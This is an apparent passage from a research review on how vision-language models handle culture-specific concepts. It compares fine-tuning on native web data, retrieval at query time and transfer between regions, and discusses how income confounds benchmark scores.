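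Real web images can work very well if a language has enough of them. *WAON* contains 155 million image-text pairs from Japanese web pages. Fine-tuning a small SigLIP 2 model on them raised its accuracy on 374 Japanese cultural concepts from 87.8% to 95.1%, while fine-tuning on translated English captions lowered it to 76.8%. *WAON* still gave higher accuracy than the translated captions, 91.6% versus 85.7%, when the researchers cut each dataset to 10 million pairs and filtered them all the same way.

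Such data may also partly solve the batch problem without deliberate pairing. In the smaller datasets, the typical Japanese concept appears in 608 of the 10 million native captions but only 67 of the translated ones. With the researchers' batch size of 8,192, the chance that a given look-alike of that frequency appears in a batch is about 39% for native captions and 5% for translated ones. Nobody has tested how much of the improvement comes from this difference. Few languages have as much web content as Japanese, so smaller ones would need a different source of pictures.

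### Fine-tuning multimodal language models

Generated text carries less risk when the pictures are real and the facts come from a database. Nyandwi and colleagues built CulturalGround, the 22 million questions used to train CulturalPangea, this way. They chose 76 properties in Wikidata, such as a person's birthplace or a building's heritage status, and downloaded one to three pictures of each entity from Wikimedia. They used templates to turn each fact into a question and answer. To stop famous entities from dominating, they limited the number of properties per entity to the median for its country.

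Language models then rewrote the questions to sound natural without giving away the entity's name, and added background to the answers. Other models removed questions that did not fit the picture. The added background could contain errors, but the core of each answer comes from Wikidata. The method's main weakness is that Wikidata has many facts about people and buildings but few about customs or social norms.

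Nyandwi and colleagues trained CulturalPangea on 13 million of these questions and 5 million multiple-choice versions, adding 5.8 million general examples to preserve its other skills. Its scores on two general multilingual tests fell by 2 to 3% early in training, then rose above their starting levels. On ALM-Bench, a test of cultural questions in many languages, its score rose by 3.6 points on average, but by far more in some less-resourced languages, including 15.0 points in Sinhala, 10.9 in Hebrew and 9.1 in Irish.

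Customs are harder to find in databases and photographs, so Yerukola and colleagues used generated pictures to teach models about them. They took descriptions of social norms from CANDLE, the corpus behind GlobalRG, and used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate 64,288 training pictures, which no person checked. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each picture, describing first what it shows and then why that is appropriate, offensive or neutral in the relevant country.

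The test pictures came from different generators and from the web, so the results show how well the training carries over to real photographs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Test pictures | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 37.3 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Generated, then edited | 40.5 | 48.7 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
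| Real photographs | 28.2 | 36.4 | 32.6 | 35.9 |

Both models improved on real photographs, but the smaller model improved about half as much as it did on generated images, and the larger model about a third as much. Real photographs make up 7% of the test, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on generated images.

The smaller model's accuracy on pairs of pictures rose most in the regions where it is usually weakest, by 15 to 25 points in South Asia, South East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 8 to 11 points in Europe. It fell by 11.5 points for Argentina. The model's F1 score rose by 21 points for neutral behaviour and 18 for offensive behaviour but by less than one for appropriate behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from answering "appropriate" less often rather than from knowing more about customs.

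## The case for looking up cultural knowledge at query time

Fine-tuning adds only the concepts that somebody has collected, and no training set will ever hold every local dish, garment and ceremony. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model could instead search a reference work when a query involves something unfamiliar, and use the description or example picture it finds to answer. Adding a concept then takes one new entry and no training, and people can correct wrong entries.

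### From a picture to an entry

A typical system works like image retrieval, but with the user's photo as the query. An encoder such as CLIP indexes the text, pictures or both of each knowledge-base entry in advance, and the system finds the entries most similar to the photo. A slower step often reranks them. The system then gives a multimodal language model the text of the best entries, along with the photo and the question.

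Looking up a concept at query time could supply its name, which is what models most often lack. Nikandrou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 answers far more questions about a concept correctly when given its name than when given a picture, and *Tanawpamana* (2026) reports a similar difference for geographical facts about Philippine heritage sites. If the knowledge base contains photographs, the encoder only has to give two photos of bayongs similar vectors, even if it never learned the word "bayong".

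If the encoder gives a bayong nearly the same vector as an ordinary basket, the search fails and the model receives accurate text about the wrong object. This is a serious risk because the encoders used for the search often have the same gaps that the lookup is meant to fill. *CM2* (2026), a system for questions about culture, still relies partly on CLIP's image vectors to search its 3,715 entries.

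*CAIRe*, a method for scoring a picture's relevance to a culture, shows both the promise and the risk of looking up cultural knowledge. It uses mSigLIP, the multilingual version of SigLIP, to search BabelNet, a knowledge base of six million entries with pictures and descriptions. Given a photo of a djembe, a West African drum, *CAIRe* finds the 20 entries with the most similar pictures, such as the djembe, the ashiko and the talking drum. It then picks the entry whose name has the text vector closest to the photo's vector. A multimodal language model uses the photo and that entry's Wikipedia article to rate the photo's relevance to each culture from 1 to 5. Each culture is rated independently, so one picture can score highly for several.

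Choosing an entry by name depends on mSigLIP having learned that name, a problem that comparing pictures avoids. If it has not learned the word "djembe", it can choose a different drum with a more familiar name even when the right entry is among the 20.

The method still helped a great deal with rare concepts. On 68 culture-specific concepts, with labels from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's F1 score rose from 41.0 without lookup to 65.5 with the article. A list of the 20 names without any article raised it to 54.8. Lookup helped much less on GlobalRG's universal concepts, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.66 for real photographs and from 0.52 to 0.56 for generated ones.

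For real photographs, the correlation was lower for Mexico (0.58), Egypt (0.60) and Nigeria (0.61) than for India and Russia (both 0.74). The researchers suggest that mSigLIP's training data and BabelNet's coverage are responsible. That may be part of the reason, but a shortage of data can hardly explain why the United States scored only 0.59.

### Giving a model the right definition

A correct entry is useful only if the model can apply it to the picture. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tests this step alone by using preselected entries. Models answered 1,060 yes-or-no questions about whether a photo shows a particular concept, such as the thavil, a South Indian drum. When the answer is no, the photo usually shows something with a similar look or use. The models answered without help, with the concept's Wikipedia summary, with a captioned example picture, or with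 both.

The summary alone lowered the score of every open model tested, and all of them answered "yes" more often. Of the seven that could also take example pictures, only two did better with both the summary and a picture than with neither. When the wrong answers came from a different category, such as an animal in place of a drink, the summary helped most models or did little harm. The difficulty was therefore mainly with look-alikes, since much of a description of a thavil, for example, also fits other drums.

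The entries themselves were informative enough. People who did not know the concepts had an F1 score of 73 with the summary, 75 with the picture and 81 with both. However, the open models date from 2024 and have at most 11 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 88.9 without help, compared with 79.1 for the best open model, but Nikandrou and colleagues did not test whether definitions improved its score.

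### RAVENEA and the gains by model size

Two larger benchmarks test the search and the answer together. *RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, uses 1,868 pictures from eight countries, with 2,331 questions from CVQA and 655 captions from another dataset. GPT-4o described each picture, and a word-matching search used the description to find ten English Wikipedia articles. Annotators judged whether each article concerned the right country, the right topic and something visible in the picture. They could also name a better article the search had missed.

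They did so for 26% of the Mexican pictures and 20% of the Korean ones, but for fewer than 1% of the Nigerian and Indonesian ones. The low figure for Nigeria may only mean that English Wikipedia contained nothing better, since Nigeria also had the smallest share of relevant judgements, 34%.

CLIP ranked a relevant article first for 61% of the test pictures, and for 72% after fine-tuning on the annotators' judgements. Fine-tuning improved SigLIP 2 only from 55% to 57%. Li and colleagues then gave 17 models the first 256 words of the top-ranked article. When the fine-tuned CLIP ranked the articles, the models' average accuracy on the questions rose from 67.1% to 73.3%. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three families of models, along with a control that used articles about unrelated countries.

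| Model | No article | Article found by fine-tuned CLIP | Unrelated article |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 64.1 | 76.1 | 60.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 71.3 | 81.3 | 67.0 |
| InternVL3 78B | 84.2 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 62.7 | 64.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.6 | 69.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 83.3 | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.5 | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.4 | 79.9 | 74.6 |

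The large models barely improved, and GPT-4.1 fell from 86.6% to 86.1%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 209 questions, which would make that drop a single question.

The average also depends heavily on three models. Qwen3-VL 2B gained 31.6 points, Phi-4 Multimodal 26.8 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B 17.3, together more than two thirds of the total gain. The other 14 models gained an average of 2.1 points. The three models with the largest gains all had suspiciously low starting scores. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for example, started ten points behind the smaller 3B version, so something besides missing knowledge, such as trouble with the required answer format, may have lowered its score. But unrelated articles barely changed that score, so the relevant ones must have contributed to the gain.

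The main score for captions is the share that mention the picture's country or its adjective, such as "Nigerian". With lookup, this share rose from 57.5% to 68.8%. A caption that misdescribes a ceremony but names the right country gets full credit, so the increase is better evidence that lookup helps a model identify the country than that it helps the model understand the scene. Li and colleagues chose this score because standard caption scores did not agree with people's preferences, but they checked that on only ten pictures.

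### M4-RAG and the harm from wrong evidence

In *M4-RAG* (CVPR 2026), Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues tested lookup on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has over 80,000 picture-question pairs covering 42 languages and 189 countries. It combines CVQA with WorldCuisines, a set of questions about food. In one example, models without lookup mistook a picture of chitranna, an Indian lemon rice, for yellow rice or biryani. A search that used both the picture and the question found text about lemon rice and led to the right answer.

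The next table gives accuracy in per cent with the better of two such search methods, from the detailed results of *M4-RAG* (2025).

| Model | CVQA, no lookup | CVQA, lookup | Food, no lookup | Food, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.3 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 56.3 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 68.8 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 62.9 |
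| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.5 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 58.5 | 62.0 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

Lookup generally helped small models more, and it made the largest Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL models slightly worse. But Qwen2.5-VL 32B gained about three points on both tests, and the smallest Qwen3-VL lost a point on food. Captioning the picture and searching with the caption was worse than no lookup for every model on both tests.

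Part of the pattern is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly by itself, lookup corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers, and a share $r$ of its right answers survive. Its accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,c-a\,(1-r)$$

If lookup corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains ten percentage points and a model that starts at 75% gains nothing. Even if the better model uses the evidence equally well, it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

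Anugraha and colleagues also had a model rate the retrieved passages from 1 to 5. When passages were rated below 2, models kept only 40% to 60% of their right answers. With the best passages, they kept 95% to 100% and corrected 80% to 90% of their wrong ones. Large models were harder to mislead but corrected fewer errors. Anugraha and colleagues think this is because large models rely more on what they already know. Large models probably also correct fewer errors because the questions they get wrong are harder.

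The search seems to be the main weakness. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the food questions rose to 78.4% when it was given a human-written description of the dish. When that description was used only as the search query, and the model was given the retrieved passages instead, accuracy was 62.7%, lower than without lookup.

Real searches may be even harder than searching Anugraha and colleagues' collection, which they assembled with queries that included the correct answers, making it more likely to contain the relevant article. On text-only cultural questions in *MSQA* (2026), web search added four to five points for GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite but nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2, partly because search engines index local sources poorly. *CORAL* (2026) points out that rewording or translating a query cannot help if local evidence is missing or buried under sources from elsewhere.

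Finding a local source may not be enough either. When Anugraha and colleagues translated the ideal evidence from English into the language of the question, accuracy fell by as much as 32.4 points in less-resourced languages. But the only good description of some dishes or ceremonies may be in such a language.

### Models that run their own searches

In RAVENEA and M4-RAG, the system searches once and the model has to work with the results. Newer systems let the model direct the search. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), the model can crop part of a picture, run a reverse image search on it, compare the thumbnails with the original and check the proposed name against web pages. Comparing thumbnails gives the model a chance to reject a wrong match before it reads an article about it.

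This could change the result for large models. *Visual-Seeker* (2026) reports that a similar process improved every model it was added to and more than doubled Claude 4 Sonnet's score. But those tests use general questions designed to require search, and large models may already know the answers to many of CVQA's questions. Neither system was tested on cultural questions, so it is unclear whether active search would help a strong model with an ogene or a bayong.

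### What this means for drawing boxes

All the results so far concern answers, captions or ratings. The grounding tests in GlobalRG and RICE-VL give the model only a picture and a text prompt, and Li and colleagues leave recognising culture-specific objects to future work. *VietMEAgent* (2025) combines bounding boxes with a knowledge base, but the knowledge base helps only to explain objects that the system has already found. For example, a detector trained on twelve categories of Vietnamese objects finds and labels a bánh xèo, a savoury pancake, and the system then looks up the label.

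Grounding should make the search easier, because the user supplies the name. A system asked to box a bayong can search for that word and fetch a photo without recognising anything. The model must then match the photo or description to one object in a crowded scene, which is harder. CROPE is the closest test of that ability, and the models tested on it mostly failed when the alternatives looked similar.

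Researchers have begun to test this directly on other kinds of objects. In *Multimodal Reference Visual Grounding* (2025), a model chooses useful pictures from a large reference collection and uses them to draw a box around a target. In *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), leading models given a few example pictures and detailed descriptions struggled to detect unfamiliar things, for example in X-rays and thermal images.

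Agarwal and colleagues' results on Japanese food showed that a few photographs can contain enough information to locate an object, but the researchers had to train a new word for each dish beforehand. A lookup system would have to get the same benefit from photographs it fetches at query time, and nobody appears to have tested that on culture-specific objects.

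## Whether gains carry over from one culture to another

Fine-tuning needs pictures of each concept, and lookup needs an entry for each one. Both would take much less work if a model that learned about some cultures also got better at others. In the strict sense, transfer means that training on some cultures helps with cultures missing from the training data. Several papers report that their gains "generalise", but this can also mean that average accuracy over all regions rose, or that the gap between the best and worst regions shrank.

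In an invented example, a developer adds European and West African pictures to a model's training data but none from South Asia. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent before the change and in three possible outcomes after it.

| Region | Before | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 80 | 92 | 80 | 86 |
| West Africa | 50 | 53 | 65 | 53 |
| South Asia (no pictures added) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
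| Average | 63.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Gap between best and worst | 30 | 39 | 20 | 33 |

The average rises by five points in all three results, but South Asia improves only in result C. The gap widens in results A and C and narrows in result B.

### Gains by region and language

The translated global data that Pouget and colleagues used improved results on Dollar Street for Africa and South America but somewhat worsened them for North America and Europe. It also narrowed the gap between the richest and poorest homes from 32.5 to 27.4 points, though some of the narrowing may come from worse results for richer homes.

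On the MaRVL concepts, the global data helped with Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese but not with Tamil. The result for Swahili is unclear, because Pouget and colleagues name only Tamil as an exception in their main text but list Swahili as unchanged too in a chart caption. A lack of benefit for Swahili would not be surprising. Swahili pages supplied only 0.046% of the 100 billion pairs that Wang and colleagues collected, so dropping a language filter probably adds few pictures from East Africa.

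Nguyen and colleagues found that translating captions before filtering, instead of filtering the originals, raised accuracy in all six GeoDE regions. When both methods kept the top 30% of pairs, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on average. Africa gained the most, at 5.5 points, followed by Europe. If the average weights regions equally, Europe gained at least 3.9 points, so the gap between Europe and Africa shrank by at most 1.6 points. The gain for Africa also depends on how strict the filter is. When both methods kept the top 20%, which gave each its best overall average, accuracy in the lowest-scoring region rose by only 2.1 points.

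Africa gained most, which Nguyen and colleagues did not expect, since African languages make up a small part of the data and translation added more pairs from European languages. This could be transfer, with pictures from elsewhere helping with African ones. But many people in Africa write in French, English or Portuguese, so a caption's language is a poor guide to where the picture comes from.

Wang and colleagues also break down their GeoDE results by region. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Africa and Europe, the worst and best regions for every model. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

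| Model size | Training pairs | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 billion | 89.4 | 94.1 | 4.7 |
| Smallest | 10 billion | 88.4 | 94.0 | 5.5 |
| Smallest | 100 billion | 88.8 | 93.3 | 4.4 |
| Middle | 1 billion | 92.0 | 95.2 | 3.2 |
| Middle | 10 billion | 91.8 | 95.8 | 4.0 |
| Middle | 100 billion | 93.5 | 96.2 | 2.8 |
| Largest | 1 billion | 91.5 | 95.2 | 3.6 |
| Largest | 10 billion | 93.4 | 96.5 | 3.0 |
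| Largest | 100 billion | 93.6 | 96.3 | 2.7 |

Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs narrowed the gap at every model size, but only the middle-sized model clearly improved in Africa. For the smallest model, the gap narrowed mostly because performance in Europe fell. That model also has a smaller gap with 100 billion pairs than with 1 billion, even though it does worse in all six regions. GIVL's gap on film stills was also narrower partly because it was less accurate on Western stills.

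A gap measured in points also shrinks when errors fall by the same proportion everywhere. The largest model made 1.8 times as many errors on African pictures as on European ones when trained on 1 billion pairs, and 1.7 times as many when trained on 100 billion. On Dollar Street, its gap between the richest and poorest homes barely changed, at 32.2, 33.0 and 32.1 points for the three dataset sizes. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces such disparities, but their evidence comes mainly from GeoDE.

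The results by language come close to testing transfer, because a few languages had almost no training data. Crossmodal-3600 uses the same photographs for every language, so a better image encoder could in principle help with all of them. When the training data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, the largest model's accuracy at finding the right Finnish caption rose from 43% to 67%. Accuracy rose only from 5% to 7% for Quechua and stayed at about 1% for Maori, so what the model learned about images helped little in languages whose words it had hardly seen.

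### Training on one continent at a time

*CultureVLM* reports a more direct test of whether gains carry over. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 19,682 concepts from Wikipedia, such as Peking opera and Florence Cathedral, covering 188 countries. They collected five pictures of each concept from Google Images, and GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions ask what the picture shows, while others ask about the concept's background or its role in an imagined scene. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaVA-1.5 7B on each continent's questions and tested every copy on all five continents.

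The table shows the percentage of concepts that each copy recognised. Before fine-tuning, the model recognised 51.2% overall.

| Fine-tuned on | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.8 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Asia | 75.8 | 88.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Europe | 77.6 | 75.6 | 86.9 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| Americas | 75.4 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 86.0 | 76.1 |
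| Oceania | 64.1 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 84.0 |

Most of the gain appears to carry over. The copy trained on Asian concepts recognised 75.8% of the African ones, ten points fewer than the copy trained on African concepts. For each continent, the copy trained on its concepts beat the best of the others by 8 to 13 points. That advantage comes partly from memorisation, because the training set includes every test concept, though with different pictures.

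However, much of the transferred gain may have little to do with culture. The percentages for Oceania imply that its test covered about 380 of the 11,085 concepts, so its training set was presumably also small, perhaps a few thousand questions. Training on it still raised recognition on the other continents to between 63% and 65%. When the researchers cut the full training set to 5%, or about one question for every two concepts, scores fell only slightly, even though the model cannot have learned most of the concepts from so few questions.

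The transfer between subjects is also suspiciously good. A copy trained only on food, plants, animals, scenery and markets recognised 69% of the concepts in history and landmarks. It could have learned how GPT-4o writes its questions, including how the right option tends to differ from the wrong ones, since pictures of dishes and plants can hardly teach a model what a particular cathedral looks like.

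On questions about cultural background, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored almost ten points lower than the 7B version before fine-tuning, but slightly higher after fine-tuning on data from all continents. A larger model of the same family should do at least as well, so something about the questions or the prompts had probably lowered its first score.

Some evidence suggests that the 7B model learned more than how to answer GPT-4o's questions. After fine-tuning, its score on ScienceQA, a general set of multiple-choice questions, fell slightly from 70.1% to 69.3%, so it had not simply become better at multiple choice. It also improved by 7% on average on CVQA, whose questions come from a different project. But the CVQA test used a model trained on data from all continents, so it doesn't show whether the gains carry over to cultures missing from the training data.

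Training on all continents together shrank the gap between the best and worst continents from 9.5 to 1.3 points over all three types of question. The training covered every culture in the test, which is a much easier condition than transfer.

### Between the United States and Asia

Ordinary classification avoids the problem of question style. In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) used geotagged Flickr photographs from the United States and Asia, sorted into 205 kinds of place and 600 kinds of object. They further trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on one region's photographs and tested it on photographs from both. The table shows percentage accuracy.

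| Test pictures | Trained on American pictures | Trained on Asian pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Asian places | 36.3 | 49.6 |
| American places | 56.4 | 21.0 |
| Asian objects | 37.0 | 60.4 |
| American objects | 56.4 | 40.4 |

Models trained on the wrong region still do much better than guessing, which would be right less than 1% of the time, so a good deal carries over. But their accuracy is 13 to 35 points lower than that of models trained on the right region. The largest drop, on American places, is probably exaggerated because the Asian training pictures of places were labeled from Flickr tags, which are less reliable than the hand-made labels on the American ones.

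To explain the losses, Kalluri and colleagues divide a picture $x$ of category $y$ into its background $b$ and the object itself, $f$. If the two are independent within a category, then

$$P(x,y)=P(b\mid y)\,P(f\mid y)\,P(y)$$

and each factor can differ between regions. Backgrounds differ when the same animal lives in a different landscape. Objects differ in design, as candles and castles do. The last factor is how common each category is, and Asia has more monasteries while the United States has more baseball stadiums.

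Kalluri and colleagues then evened out the number of pictures per category, removing about a quarter of the categories because they had too few. For the network trained on American pictures, the drop from American to Asian pictures shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for places and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. Differences in how common the categories are therefore explain perhaps a third of the drop for places and a fifth for objects. Most of the rest presumably comes from differences in how the objects and their surroundings look.

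Kalluri and colleagues tried eight methods of adapting a network with unlabelled pictures from the new region. All eight did worse than no adaptation, in both directions and for both places and objects. A later winning competition entry, *Self-training solutions for the ICCV 2023 GeoNet Challenge* (2023), had more success on a related task in which some categories exist in only one region. Adapting to Asian pictures raised its score from 71.1 to 74.6. The competition's baseline scored 53.6, so most of the entry's lead came from a better starting model.

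Larger networks with far more pretraining, including CLIP, were more accurate but still fell short on Asian pictures when fine-tuned only on American ones. They did better when fine-tuned on Asian pictures.

### Which countries can stand in for others

If the loss comes from differences in how things look, pictures from a country where they look similar should be better substitutes than pictures from elsewhere. Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Annotations on a Budget* with GeoDE and Dollar Street, which together had 80,801 usable pictures of 94 topics from 52 countries. For every topic in every country, they averaged the image vectors from CLIP, ALIGN and BLIP-2. They then measured how alike a topic looks in two countries by the cosine similarity of the two averages.

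Researchers chose one country at random for each topic and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors to identify the topics. They then replaced some, none or all of the chosen country's training pictures with pictures of the same topic from other sources. With all the original pictures, accuracy was 91.1%. Substitutes from the most similar countries preserved accuracy better than those from the least similar ones, and the difference grew as more pictures were replaced. Results with pictures from ImageNet and LAION generally fell between the two. When at least half of the originals were gone, adding pictures from dissimilar countries or from ImageNet and LAION could give lower accuracy than adding none.

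The result follows partly from the test's design, because CLIP's vectors both helped to choose the similar countries and served as the classifier's input. The test withholds only one topic from a country, so the classifier may have trained on that country's kitchens but not its toothbrushes. Even so, the result is good evidence that the choice of substitute matters.

Geographic distance is apparently a poor guide to that choice. Across all pairs of countries, the correlation between distance and visual similarity was −0.01. Ignat and colleagues give the example of Tunisia, which looked more like Bolivia, 9,773 km away, than like Austria, 1,362 km away. They suggest that income, climate or history may matter more.

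The example is weak, though. Austria had only 11 pictures and Bolivia 37, and Ignat and colleagues required at least ten per topic, so the comparison covers one topic for Austria and at most three for Bolivia. The measure also includes backgrounds. Two countries with identical toothbrushes can get a low similarity if people keep them in a bathroom cup in one country and on a piece of wood in the other.

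Religious buildings varied most between countries, with an average similarity of 0.76, and hats varied least, at 0.96. A developer with a limited budget could therefore collect images of hats from a few countries but would need images of religious buildings from many.

### Shared features or general skill

Transfer has two main explanations. One is that cultures share visual features, so learning to recognise clay stoves in one country helps with clay stoves in another. The other is that any additional training of the right kind improves general skills, such as matching pictures to words or understanding a test's questions.

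Ignat and colleagues' experiment favours shared features, since general skill would not explain why pictures from similar countries work better than the same share of pictures from dissimilar ones. The results in *CultureVLM* seem to fit general skill better. Each copy's scores on continents other than its own differed by less than four points, and the copies trained on Asia and Europe, which have the most data, did best overall. If shared features were responsible, one would expect clearly higher scores on continents that had more in common with the training continent. However, continents are broad categories, and an average over all of Asia could hide strong links between, say, Indian and East African food.

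Nguyen and colleagues' results are also consistent with better general skill. Translating before filtering improved scores on 28 of their 38 tests, and some of the largest gains were on satellite images, which have little to do with household culture. The gain may have been largest for Africa simply because the model had more errors to correct there.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a concept such as the bayong. General skill would help a model use whatever it has already learned about bags. Shared features could help it recognize the object as a woven bag, but could also make it confuse the bayong with a similar bag from another country. Pouget and colleagues' English-only model made this kind of mistake with Tehran's Milad Tower, and Agarwal and colleagues found it with two similar Indian sweets. Similarity helps when two things share a name, but it can cause errors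 otherwise. Kalluri and colleagues and Ignat and colleagues tested only categories found in many places, so their results may not apply to culture-specific concepts.

An experiment could separate the explanations by fine-tuning three copies of one model on equal amounts of material, with questions in the same format. One copy would train on a culture whose objects resemble those of the test culture, another on a culture whose objects do not, and a control on something unrelated to culture, such as machine parts. None of the material could include the test culture. Suppose the original model scores 50% on the test culture, the control 58%, the copy trained on the dissimilar culture 59% and the copy trained on the similar one 65%. General skill would then account for eight points of the last copy's 15-point gain, and visual similarity for about six. If all three copies scored 58%, the cultural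 material would have added nothing.

*CultureVLM* lacks such a control. Running its questions without the pictures would be an easy first check, because any gain that remained could not come from recognising what the pictures show. The studies that hold out a region or a country's pictures measure only classification and multiple-choice answers, so extending their design to retrieval and grounding would require tests of ranking images and drawing boxes.

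## Whether the tests measure culture or something else

Researchers can tell whether a gain carries over between cultures only if their tests measure culture. Most of the evidence consists of scores by country or region. Countries also differ in income, in who takes the photographs and in how often a flag or street sign reveals the location, so the scores could be accurate and still have little to do with culture.

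### Rich homes and poor homes

Income is the most serious rival explanation. Much of the evidence comes from Dollar Street, and DeVries and colleagues note that its photographers set out to show everyday life at different income levels. Pouget and colleagues' English-only model was right on 29.9% of the pictures from homes living on less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from homes living on about $2,000 or more. Training on translated global data narrowed this gap by only about five percentage points.

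A larger dataset had even less effect. When Wang and colleagues increased theirs from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the gap narrowed from 32.5 to 29.0 points for their smallest model, widened from 29.7 to 30.4 for the middle-sized one, and stayed at about 32 for the largest.

Income alone could produce a gap between continents, because Dollar Street's African homes are much poorer than its European ones. The table shows the number of pictures in each group, taken from *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023).

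| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

Suppose a model gets 65% right in low-income homes, 80% in medium-income homes and 90% in high-income homes, and region makes no difference. With these picture counts, it would still score 72% on Africa and 85% on Europe. Researchers can't fully correct for income using Dollar Street alone, because it has no low-income European homes to compare with the African ones.

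In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) measured the effect of income on retrieval. For each topic, they had CLIP rank every picture in Dollar Street and kept as many of the top results as there were correct pictures. These results included only 13.5% of the correct pictures from the poorest quarter of the collection. For "toilet paper", the results included 86.5% of the correct pictures from the richest quarter and 7.3% from the poorest.

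CLIP might still label some of the missing pictures correctly. The test ranks all the pictures for a topic together by their similarity to it, and CLIP gave those from the poorest homes an average similarity of 0.233, against 0.256 for the richest. A picture of a stove from a poor home can be closer to the word "stove" than to any other label and still rank below hundreds of stoves from rich homes. Somebody searching the collection would then miss it, just as if CLIP had mislabelled it.

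Nwatu and colleagues also averaged CLIP's image vectors for four topics, such as beds and floors, in Nigeria, Colombia and India. Pictures from poor homes in one country tended to resemble pictures from poor homes in the other two more than pictures from rich homes. This suggests that country is the wrong unit of comparison for at least some household items.

### Country names as hints about income

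If income matters this much, adding a country's name to a query may work partly because the name suggests how rich the homes are. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, tested queries such as "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon" on a multilingual version of SigLIP. They used the names of all 63 countries in Dollar Street, regardless of which country a picture came from. The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points, compared with the same query without a country.

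| Country named in the query | Poorest homes | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | Richest homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
| Lower-middle income | +4.2 | −4.3 | −15.3 | −16.9 |
| Upper-middle income | +2.4 | −3.7 | −12.9 | −14.7 |
| Rich | −2.1 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −5.6 |

The name of a poor country helped find pictures from poor homes in general. When the researchers divided both homes and countries into a richer and a poorer half, 48 of the 63 country names worked best for homes in the matching half.

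Geography still had some effect. For pictures from lower-income African homes, the names of African countries raised recall by 9.4 points on average, while those of Asian countries lowered it by 1.4. Income alone does not easily explain this, because every country in that comparison had lower-income homes in the collection.

In 35 of 39 countries, queries translated into a local language retrieved fewer of the country's lower-income pictures than English queries did, and the best of the 28 languages tested was almost never the local one. The language of a query therefore seems to be a poor way to direct this model towards a particular culture.

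Income and culture can't be fully separated, because what people cook on or sleep on depends on what they can afford and is also part of how they live. But the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If CLIP fails on poor homes everywhere, training it on pictures from rich homes in Lagos may do little to improve its accuracy on poor homes in Nigeria, while pictures from poor homes in India might help.

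### Dark rooms, rough textures and doubtful labels

Gustafson and colleagues tried to identify what it is about the pictures that causes the errors. Ten annotators in South East Asia compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three standard examples of the same object. They marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour or texture, set each picture apart. For each factor, Gustafson and colleagues then calculated

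$$\frac{P(\text{factor}\mid\text{error})-P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

which is 0 if the factor is as common among a model's errors as among all the pictures. For CLIP it was 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion (something hiding part of the object) and 0.73 for objects that look small. In low-income homes, the factors most closely linked to errors were texture, occlusion and dark lighting.

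Dark lighting and occlusion have more to do with small, badly lit rooms than with culture. Image resolution, another possible cause, had almost no correlation with accuracy. Texture, however, can reflect a real difference between the objects, since an earth floor looks different from a tiled one however well it is photographed. Annotators marked texture for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% from high-income ones, and floors and ceilings were among the things that differed most.

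The way these factors were defined also partly explains their link to errors. The standard examples were mostly pictures that an ImageNet classifier had recognised with the highest confidence, so a marked factor is by definition a difference from pictures that such a classifier recognises easily.

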